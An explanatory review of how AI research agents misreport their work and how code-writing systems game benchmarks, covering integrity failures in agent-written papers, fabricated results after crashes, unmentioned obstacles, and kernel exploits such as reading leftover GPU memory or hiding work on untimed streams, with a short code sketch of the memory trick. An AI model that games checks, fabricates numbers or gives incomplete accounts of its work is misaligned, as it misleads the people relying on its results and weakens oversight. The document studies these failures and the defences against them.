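*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more time and clearer rules. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Nobody had yet published any of these follow-ups. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up, 135 in total. They had no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times so that they could review and improve their work. The instructions also set out rules for honest reporting. For example, every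 number in the paper had to match an entry in the logs.

No paper met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 broke at least one of the integrity rules. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. The table shows the agents' results on the integrity rules alone.

| Model | Rules met on average (%) | Papers meeting every rule (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of rules (of 15) |
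|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 0 | 0 |

A paper fails if it breaks a single rule, so the 114 failures may be less serious than they sound. But the six agents with no passing paper broke at least a third of the rules on average, which is too many to be explained by a stray typing error.

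GPT-6 Astra, which has by far the best record in the table, also graded all the papers, including its own. In one of two tests of its reliability, Lee and colleagues had it grade 52 papers four times each. It gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. This shows that GPT-6 Astra is the more consistent grader, but it could still be consistently lenient towards its own work.

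They also asked the scientists to criticise some of the papers, then compared the criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with all 41 comments on whether a paper had met its goal, and with 83% of the comments on major weaknesses that the grading rules covered. But GPT-6 Astra wrote none of those papers, and the scientists assessed goals, weaknesses and quality, not whether the numbers matched the logs. The comparison also started from the scientists' criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper would have scored well.

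GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other models is therefore uncertain. The improvement in newer models is probably real, because Anthropic's models improved too, from 59.5% of the rules met by Claude Opus 5 to 90.4% by Claude Opus 5.5. A judge's bias toward its own work or its own company's models would not explain that gain.

To find out how the papers went wrong, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs. In 58, they found lenient self-verification, meaning that the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented or worked around the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. Lee and colleagues state that the sample covered all nine agents, but it came from 105 papers, the number that seven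 agents would have written, so it may leave out the two newest models.

One of the lenient checks passed an incomplete set of experiments. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included only one setting for each family. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but the program took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported "41/41" complete, although the plan called for 45 runs. The agent relied on this program again in later reviews, so the four experiments stayed missing.

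This agent had missed the flaw, so it could have claimed in good faith that all its experiments were complete. Some of the 68 papers with false claims of completed work may have arisen the same way. The integrity results therefore show how often papers misdescribed the work behind them, without showing how often the agent knew the description was false.

In another of the 64 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that its method had failed. The method beat the baseline when the agent fitted it to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, but lost when the agent fitted it to all the data. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also needed too much data and did worse on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. The agent then wrote the paper around these results, reported that it had failed to find a better method, and checked that its records were complete.

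### Adding caveats instead of redesigning the study

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on the research questions of two unpublished papers also reported their failures. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. The researchers call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their paper. The authors then grade the agent's work.

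Over six days, each agent could send drafts to a reviewer agent that saw only the finished PDF and a conference's review form. Each agent could also use three outside AI review tools. The reviewer agent never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, though the paper gives the number of rounds as fifteen in one place and "dozens" in another. The human authors also rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

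The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. In the persona study, an expert complained that the traits the agent tested looked hand-picked, and the agent's final self-review had already described them that way. In the other study, the agent tried six hand-designed statistics based on a model's internal activity, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internals held no useful signal. The expert called this "a huge leap", and the agent's reviewer had already objected that the six failures did not prove the general claim.

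The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until they could describe the paper as honest. They also ran more experiments, but did not rethink the basic design. The agent looking for a detector rejected six approaches within the first fourteen hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. It never tried a fundamentally different approach in the remaining days. Ten rounds of review each ended in "Weak Reject", and the agent submitted its final draft with 59% of its budget for model use unspent.

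Kirgis and colleagues could not tell how good the AI reviewer was. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewer was also milder than the human experts. It listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight and mentioned it in their final reports, although the other reviews were much harsher.

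Both agents did give up their original, more marketable claims and report negative results when the evidence went against them. In the persona study, a fair comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. The researchers also found five cases in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better.

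AutoResearchEval reports much worse results than the shadow evaluations, with unsound headline claims in most runs. The difference may come from the set-up, since its agents reviewed their work in a single final stage, while those in the shadow evaluations received criticism from a separate reviewer over many rounds. It may also come from the labelling, or from chance, because Kirgis and colleagues studied only two main runs in depth. A further run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, ended much the same way. The agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative finding, but its experiments were too small and its reviewer rejected its drafts.

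### Why a correct diagnosis changes so little

According to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, agents report results despite finding flaws in them because nothing in the system requires the review to change the report. The same model writes the review and the report in the same run, and the review is just more text. A scaffold could block the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim.

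The paper did not test such a rule. It attributes the failure to the models rather than to any one scaffold, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. But six of the eight used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and all eight followed the same six stages, which allowed the agent to finish without acting on its review. That procedure could explain the failure just as well.

The shadow evaluations suggest that such a rule would help only partly. Their agents received criticism repeatedly and did respond to it, but the easiest response is to add a sentence. A rule that required some change would probably have removed the 22.4% from the abstract of the forecasting paper, but it would not have made the agent that was looking for a detector design a better study.

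Another possible explanation is that agents learn to submit flawed results because training rewards them for submitting work but not for withdrawing it. This is plausible, but none of the three studies examined how the models were trained, and a task's instructions could have the same effect. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, and they acknowledge that this may have led one agent to write up a negative result. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving agents the same broken experiment with and without explicit permission to withdraw it. If permission made little difference, training would be a more likely cause.

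Kirgis and colleagues emphasise that their agents lacked creative problem-solving. The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the experts' early ideas, but could not come up with a better design once those hypotheses had failed. One expert observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones. Some of the paper's other authors think the agents had become fixed on an early idea, which would lead to much the same behaviour. The agents could have started over using helper agents that had no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

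An agent can delete a false claim from its abstract even if it has no idea how to repair its experiment. A lack of ideas can therefore explain why a study stays weak, but not why the false claim stays in. The forecasting agent had also already named the comparison it needed.

Some agents in AutoResearchEval may have run out of time before they could act on their reviews. But limited resources do not explain what happened in the two main shadow evaluations, where both agents had plenty of budget left. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work much more slowly.

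### When disclosing a flaw is enough

One could defend these agents by saying that disclosing a flaw is honest. Human researchers often publish imperfect studies and list the limitations, and an agent that writes down its doubts lets readers take them into account. Lee and colleagues accept that a negative finding is not a fault in itself, but they object when an agent stops pursuing the goal it was given.

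Disclosing a flaw is enough only if the result still supports part of the claim. If all the leaf photographs had come from one farm, the classifier's accuracy after a proper split would still be a real measurement, and the caveat would tell the reader where it applies. If copies of the test photographs are in the training set, a caveat is not enough, because the 95% no longer measures what the report claims. The forecasting agent's flaw was of this second kind, since the agent itself said the finding could not be interpreted.

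Putting the caveat in the same sentence as the claim can show whether the result is still worth reporting. "The classifier was 87% accurate on leaves from one farm" is. "The GAM's error was 22.4% lower than that of a network that had barely learned anything" is true, but too weak to open an abstract. Putting the claim and the caveat in different sections makes the claim look much stronger, especially to someone who reads only the abstract or to another agent that collects headline numbers.

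Too many caveats can also obscure a result. One of the experts in the shadow evaluations thought the persona paper was so heavily hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done and found, though each caveat may have been an honest answer to a reviewer.

### Obstacles that agents do not mention

Some agents leave out the problem altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did, although they scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the failure to mention obstacles in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

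For a research agent, the missing file might hold half of the leaf photographs. The agent could train on the other half and report the accuracy as if it had used them all. Unlike the rotated copies, a missing file usually produces an error message, so the agent has already seen the problem and only has to report it. The judge in AutoResearchEval found that reports left out critical limitations in 62.2% of runs, all by older models. The GPT-6.2 results show that a newer model does not always report more fully than its predecessor.

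OpenAI also found that additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The models could evidently report the obstacles and often only needed to be told to. Such instructions may not keep working through a project that lasts for days. In the shadow evaluations, the agents acknowledged explicit rules on how long to explore before settling on an approach, but later ignored them. Both final papers also exceeded the page limit.

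## False breakthroughs announced by AI research systems

Some false results get past the agent, its developers and their tests, and become public. In February 2025 Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites the low-level programs that neural networks run on. Sakana reported that the new programs could be 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones. Within days, outsiders showed that one of the most impressive programs was slower than the one it was meant to replace, and the company apologised.

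### The AI CUDA Engineer

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, and a kernel is a program that runs on it. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication, so faster kernels make the network cheaper to train and use. Most researchers never write kernels themselves. They use PyTorch, a library that calls ready-made kernels, many of which specialists have tuned for years. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing new kernels.

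In *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models translated a PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel and then proposed faster versions over many rounds. The software ran each version and the PyTorch original on the same inputs, and counted the new kernel as correct if the outputs agreed within a small tolerance. The speedup was PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. In each round the models also saw up to five earlier kernels that had passed, sorted from slowest to fastest, so an incorrect kernel that passed with a very short running time would have become the example to follow.

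The 250 operations came from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a benchmark that also tests correctness by comparing outputs on random inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that this comparison has a weakness: KernelBench ran the reference program first, so the correct output was already in the computer's memory when the new kernel started.

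A kernel can pass such a test without computing anything. When a program asks for GPU memory, it usually gets a block that still holds whatever the last program left there, because clearing it would take time. In simplified form:

```python
expected = reference(x).cpu()            # copies the right answer, frees its GPU block
output = torch.empty(n, device="cuda")   # may get the same block, not cleared
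do_nothing(output)                       # the "kernel"
assert torch.allclose(output.cpu(), expected)   # passes
```

The kernel's output block already contains the answer, so the kernel returns it without computing anything. It finishes almost instantly, and the software records an enormous speedup.

X user @main_horse found the fault in one of Sakana's kernels by swapping the order of execution. The kernel's output matched PyTorch's when PyTorch ran first, but not when the kernel did. Sakana had listed this kernel as 150 times faster than PyTorch, but it was actually about 3 times slower. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have made the team stop and think.

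*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a Hackster news report, quotes Sakana's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that it could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. The company said it had made its tests more robust and would revise the paper. According to the report, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The team therefore knew about this kind of cheating before the announcement but had fixed only the instances it had found.

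The claim also rested on the most extreme results. Clark's newsletter from the same week, *Import AI 401*, quotes Sakana's original wording, "speedups as high as 10—100x". The median speedup in the company's report is only 1.52x, and it covers only the 186 tasks on which the system at least matched PyTorch. A few false kernels can account for all the largest speedups while barely changing the median. According to Techmeme's summary of an article in Nikkei Asia, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later said that the real gain would be closer to 10% to 100%, which is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x.

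Lange and Prasad report that the team checked its top kernels over a range of inputs and looked for trivial code. Those checks would not necessarily expose a kernel that reads leftover memory. If the reference runs first every time, it leaves the correct answer for each new input in memory.

### Correct kernels with meaningless speedups

Some inflated speedups came from flawed benchmark tasks rather than wrong answers. In September 2025, the Sakana team published a successor paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The team ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when it excluded the tasks it considered flawed.

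One excluded task averages a set of numbers down to a single value and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. A single number's share is always 1, so the correct output is the same for every input. A model wrote a kernel that outputs this constant and runs about 124 times faster than PyTorch. The model had evidently detected the flaw in the task, since a comment in its code describes the value as "always 1.0", and it used the flaw to raise the score.

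Another excluded task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, in which every number off the main diagonal is zero. The PyTorch version multiplied the full matrices, which takes about 69 billion multiplications when each has 4,096 rows and columns. The generated kernel instead scaled each row by its diagonal number, which takes about 17 million, and ran 51 times faster. Its answer was correct and the speedup was real, but a PyTorch user could get most of the gain by rewriting one line. The speedup shows that the original code was wasteful, but it is very weak evidence of the system's ability to write kernels.

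Researchers disagree about whether such a result counts. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) present a 64-fold speedup on the same task as an example of what their system can do. Their average speedup across KernelBench is 3.12 and their median is 1.42, so a minority of very large speedups must account for much of the average. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 in Sakana's results reflects the removal of some genuine speedups as well as cheating, because the team excluded tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified as having wasteful original code.

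### Work that the clock did not see

CUDA-L1 trained a language model by rewarding it for fast kernels, and during training the model found a flaw in KernelBench's timing. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only one. The generated code could create additional streams and move work onto them, so the timer stopped before the work was done. This produced an apparent 18-fold speedup that Li and colleagues call "entirely artificial", since the computation was no faster than before.

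Comparing outputs can't reveal this trick, because the kernel does eventually compute the right answer. Li and colleagues also raised the number of random test inputs from 5 to 1,000, which makes a wrong kernel less likely to pass by luck but doesn't detect false timings. They warn that people often have to inspect the code carefully to find such exploits.

This team's defences later missed a different fault. Wafer, a GPU software start-up, had adopted most of them when a false kernel passed every check. Its engineers became suspicious because "the number looked wrong", but the kernel passed again when they retested it by hand. It crashed only when they moved to a newer version of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The kernel requested more shared memory than the chip has, which the older version of ROCm allowed and the newer one blocks.

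Wafer's checks already ran each kernel several times, but they compared only the timings and discarded the outputs. The engineers added a check that the outputs agree from run to run, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

### Papers with false or misread results

Errors in a paper can be harder to see than errors in a published kernel, which anyone with the right chip can test. The paper generated by the AI Scientist-v2 system that passed peer review, whose test data overlapped with its training data, also misdescribed its results. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the developers' report on the system, notes that one caption misinterpreted the validation loss, a measure of error on data held back from training. Another figure showed a network with an attention mechanism clearly beating a plain LSTM, although the text claimed otherwise. The paper also reported 100% accuracy for the attention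 network, but accuracy fell considerably when the developers tested harder versions of the task, and they concluded that the original task was too easy.

To check for this kind of mistake during the writing stage, the model that inspects the system's plots also compared each figure with its caption and with the passages that mention it, but it did not catch the misread loss. Three human reviewers then gave the paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. They mainly asked for a better justification of the method, other kinds of network and more realistic tasks.

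The public claim here was only that a workshop had accepted a paper written by AI. The developers had submitted three papers, each the best of several complete manuscripts on its topic, and the workshop rejected the other two. The developers withdrew the accepted paper because they had agreed in advance to do so, not because of the errors.

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten machine-learning projects. In eight of them, the results it reported came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than working experiments. The execution logs show that when a program crashed or a software dependency was missing, the agent tended to write code that generated plausible numbers in place of the experiment. It did this even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results.

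The agent had detected the original error, since the crash signalled it clearly. The substitute code then ran without errors, and no step in the procedure compared its numbers with results from a real experiment. A language model reviewer with access to the code and logs identified the fabrication because it could see that no experiment had taken place. Human expert reviewers mostly read the papers and noticed numbers that made no sense. One objected that random sampling should score about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65.

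The judge with the logs found more fabrications than the humans did and gave the papers a lower average soundness score, 3.73 out of 10 against 4.42. The count of eight depends on that judge. Ten projects with a model from early 2025 are also too few to estimate how often current agents fabricate results.

### How the kernel tests changed

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab revised its KernelBench benchmark because several companies and research groups had reported problems with it. *KernelBench v0.1* lists the known exploits, including kernels that do nothing and rely on reused memory, and work run on a stream that the benchmark doesn't time. Some models also wrote a kernel but never called it, and used an ordinary PyTorch function instead.

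The most general new safeguard compares a kernel's measured time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format used here, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, which is less, so the minimum is 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish sooner can't have done the multiplication, whichever trick it used.

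This check has to be based on the work the task requires. For the diagonal matrix, a limit based on the original's 69 billion multiplications would wrongly rule out the legitimate shortcut. The check also catches only claims that exceed what the chip can do, so it may miss a fake twofold speedup over a slow original.

The laboratory also enlarged many of the problems. Dozens of them had taken only microseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could hide the difference between good and bad code. Enlarging the problems also makes fake kernels easier to spot. One original task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. If launching a kernel takes 0.005 milliseconds, a kernel that does nothing would have looked 2.6 times faster, which is believable. The enlarged task takes 6.97 milliseconds, so the same kernel would look about 1,400 times faster.

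Other changes made the outputs more informative. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had removed 43 tasks from its own version of the benchmark, some because their outputs were close to zero or barely varied. The Stanford laboratory repaired most of the flawed tasks it found, including those where softmax always gave 1. It also added an option to draw test inputs from several distributions, since numbers from a single bell curve may never trigger an error that occurs only with extreme values.

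Sakana's successor benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values. The team's new system for writing kernels also has a language model read each kernel before it runs on a GPU. The system uses three separate prompts to check whether the kernel will compile, access memory properly and compute the right numbers. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the model's answers were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These checks are useful for deciding which kernels to test first, but they are much too unreliable to replace testing.

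Random tests can also miss faults that depend on timing inside the chip. In one kernel that KernelBench had graded as correct, some threads could read partial sums before others had finished writing them. To address such errors, *KernelArmor* (2026) tries to establish that a kernel's memory accesses and threads are safe. Across 1,370 kernels, it repeatedly found optimised kernels that assume a narrower range of inputs than the surrounding code accepts. A kernel can be safe in this sense but still slow or incorrect, for example if it writes the number 1 everywhere without any memory or thread fault.

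### Speedups that disappear in a new setting

A kernel can pass genuine tests of correctness and speed and still be much less useful than one would expect from its score. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often this happens. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, the model received the best kernel so far and its measured results, then proposed a new kernel, which replaced the old one if it scored higher. After the last round, Gallego ran the final kernel in a setting not used in the search, such as a different problem size.

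In 53 cases the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel in the settings used for the search. In 16 of them (30%), the gain did not carry over to a new setting. Ten of these kernels were slower there than the starting kernel, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong answers. The table shows some of the 16, with speedups relative to the starting kernel.

| Task and model | Settings used in the search | New setting | Reason |
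|---|---|---|---|
| Step of a cryptographic proof, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for equations of degree 2 |
| Fourier transform in 3D, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code only for the measured sizes |
| Multiplication for cryptography, Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | New setting used one routine 15 times instead of 3 and ran out of fast storage |
| Check of table look-ups, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong answer | Wrong constant in code that the search never ran |
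| Goldilocks transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 | Chip was already at its limit |

Nobody had told the models to game the test. In the first case, Opus 4.7 called degree 2 "the benchmark case" in its explanation and optimised the code for it. The task's rules required code that worked for any setting and forbade fixing the settings in advance. The kernel technically complied because it read the degree at run time, but it used the fast code only if the degree was 2.

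The 30% needs adjusting in both directions. In two of the 16 cases, including the last row of the table, the improvement was sound but the chip could not run the kernel any faster. Four other kernels passed only because the task description had revealed the final setting by mistake, and the models had written special code for it. Counting those four and leaving out the two sound ones gives 18 of 53, or 34%. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared. In the final setting, one of GPT-5.5's kernels was 2.31 times as fast as the original with the disclosure and 0.68 times as fast without it.

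All the measurements come from one Apple chip, with one search per task and model. Even if the 53 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego repeated three of the searches. One repeat produced the same kind of failure through different code, and another found no speedup.

The models could not measure the final setting during the search, so better use of their test results would not have exposed these failures. They could have reasoned about it, since the rules asked for general code. But in the ten rounds that produced the kernel that ran out of fast storage, Opus 4.7 never mentioned the other mode the kernel had to work in. Checking only for correct results would also have missed most of the failures, because 14 of the 16 kernels computed correct results in the final setting.

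### Why the known cases give no error rate

In most of the kernel cases, the system's own check passed every time under the conditions in which the system had been optimised, but failed when someone changed the execution order, runtime version, or problem size. Repeating the original test would not have revealed the errors. The people who found them didn't always need to know the right answer. @main_horse only needed to know that a correct kernel gives the same result whether it runs first or second.

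Suspicion often began with a number that looked too good, so errors that produced modest numbers were more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose a company publishes 1,000 kernels, each with a claimed speedup, and 50 of the claims are false. Five of the false claims are above 100x, and the other 45 are between 1.2x and 2x. If outsiders examine only the claims above 100x, they find five errors, which suggests an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 5%. Someone who looked only at the kernels outsiders had tested could instead overestimate the rate and conclude that nearly all of the company's claims are false.

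The number of known errors also depends on how much a team publishes, so a team with several may be no more careless than a team with none. Sakana released more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its tests, so an outsider could rerun one within days. If a company had announced the same speedups without publishing its code, its claim would probably have lasted longer.

False results are more likely among announced breakthroughs than among an agent's ordinary results, because selecting results by score favours errors that raise the score. Nobody has measured how much more likely they are. That would require rerunning a random sample of announced results, including unremarkable ones, under changed conditions.

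## Whether checking learned in mathematics and coding carries over to experiments

Developers do much of their reasoning training on mathematics and programming because a computer can easily grade the answers. Models trained this way often stop partway through a solution, recheck a step and change course. If this habit carries over to experiments, research agents should catch more of their own errors as reasoning training improves, even without training on research.

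### How a reward for right answers produces rechecking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The model earned a reward for a right final answer and for using the required format, but its reasoning was not graded.

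The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the software compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose eight of the 16 attempts include a recheck and three of those are right, while only one of the other eight is. If we ignore the format reward, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The average advantage is +0.29 for attempts with a recheck and −0.29 for those without, so rechecking becomes more common.

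This reward doesn't depend on whether a check was useful. A correct attempt earns the same amount whether its rechecks caught an error or repeated a sound calculation, as does a wrong answer whether or not the model doubted it.

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered a step, which its developers called an "aha moment".

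Reinforcement learning probably strengthened this habit rather than creating it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek's base model already wrote "wait" and "verify the problem" before this training. After training, answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. In experiments with a number game, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that a model's existing tendency to verify and backtrack helped it improve under reinforcement learning.

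Models can also improve greatly without any visible rechecking. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word stayed rare in 17 of the runs, and phrases such as "let me check" did not replace it. But 13 of 14 such models began writing "wait" after training on examples of written-out reasoning.

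Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions to test whether "wait" and similar words signaled errors. After training with one reinforcement-learning recipe, the model's use of these words better distinguished errors from correct steps, but the model also used them more readily in general. The number of such words is therefore a poor measure of how well a model checks its work.

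### Training self-correction directly

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to improve an answer on a second attempt. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of mathematics problems right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected 4.6% of all answers and changed 15.8% from right to wrong.

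Training on examples of successful corrections hardly helped. The model either learned to fix the mistakes in the examples, which differed from the ones it now made, or learned to give a good first answer and not change it. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, tries to prevent both problems by having the model practise on its own current mistakes in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

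In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answered 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and correctly reached 3. On the mathematics problems, SCoRe improved the change between attempts by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of about 4.4. The training needed the true answers, but the trained model corrected itself without them.

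Grading a proof requires checking every step, not just the final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier model to predict the scores. The verifier could predict the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist, so they trained another model to check whether the cited flaws were real.

They then trained a model to write a proof and grade it. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gave 76% of its weight to the proof and 24% to the self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment could score 1. A worthless proof could score up to 0.24 if the self-assessment rated it as worthless and identified its real flaws, but it scored 0 if the self-assessment rated it as correct.

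The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. It could write many proofs and check each one 64 times. Experts confirmed the results. When the model had not fully solved a problem, it had usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

A similar reward for admitting failure might help with the agents that wrote down a fatal flaw and then reported their result anyway. Using it for experiments would require a reliable way to grade those admissions.

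### How often rechecking changes an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models rarely change their answer to a mathematics problem once they have reached one. Across eight models, more than 90% of the reflections written after the first answer kept the same answer or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

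*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included checks made before the first answer, which Kang and colleagues did not count. It used GPT-5 to label the steps and found that about 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed earlier work. Stopping rechecks that past experience suggested were unnecessary cut the text that models generated by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy overall.

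A model's checks can be good even if they confirm most of its steps. If 95% of the steps are right, a perfect checker would confirm 95% of them. Even if only one recheck in ten finds an error, a solution with 20 rechecks would contain two corrections on average. To judge the checks, we would need to know what share of the errors they catch.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), however, found that checking after the answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five corrections were to the format.

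In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used nine models' internal activity to estimate when each had settled on an answer. The models often kept writing what looked like deliberation afterwards. In 314 cases, the answer never changed during these steps, but this is partly true by definition, because the method selected steps where the internal signal barely moved. Replacing the text of such steps also left final accuracy almost unchanged, which is a stronger result.

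Training on solutions that include rechecking can still help. When Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions with more reflection, accuracy rose by about 4 points, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Similar training could lead a research agent to run fewer faulty experiments without making it better at detecting the faults that remain.

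### The argument for transfer

The case for expecting better experimental checking from mathematics and coding has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking is a general skill, so practice in one field improves it in others.
2. Catching errors in experiments requires that skill.
3. Therefore, a model that learns to check mathematics and code better will also check experiments better.

There is good evidence that reasoning in general carries over between fields. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's score on short programming problems by 24.4 points, though the training contained almost no programming. Training on chat raised it by 23.8 points, so the gain didn't depend on mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that mathematical training carried over much better when models were trained with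 reinforcement learning than when they imitated worked examples.

Transfer to tasks that require using tools is weaker. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained separate copies of one small model with reinforcement learning, each in a different field. The table shows some of the copies' scores.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 51.3 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 50.1 |
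| Mathematics | 70.4 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 50.3 |
| Coding | 55.2 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 50.6 |
| Science questions | 56.4 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 49.6 |
| Tool use | 54.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 59.1 |

Mathematics training raised the science score by almost 16 points but barely changed the tool-use score. The paper attributes the small effect on tool use to the lack of tool calls and repeated interaction in the other fields' training. Training on tool use and the other fields together worked better than training on tool use alone, so mathematics may help an agent that already has some practice with tools.

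These scores measure solving, and a model can get better at solving without getting better at checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to solve problems barely improved at judging solutions, and sometimes got worse, so checking may need its own training. Models trained to judge their own solutions also became good at judging other models' solutions.

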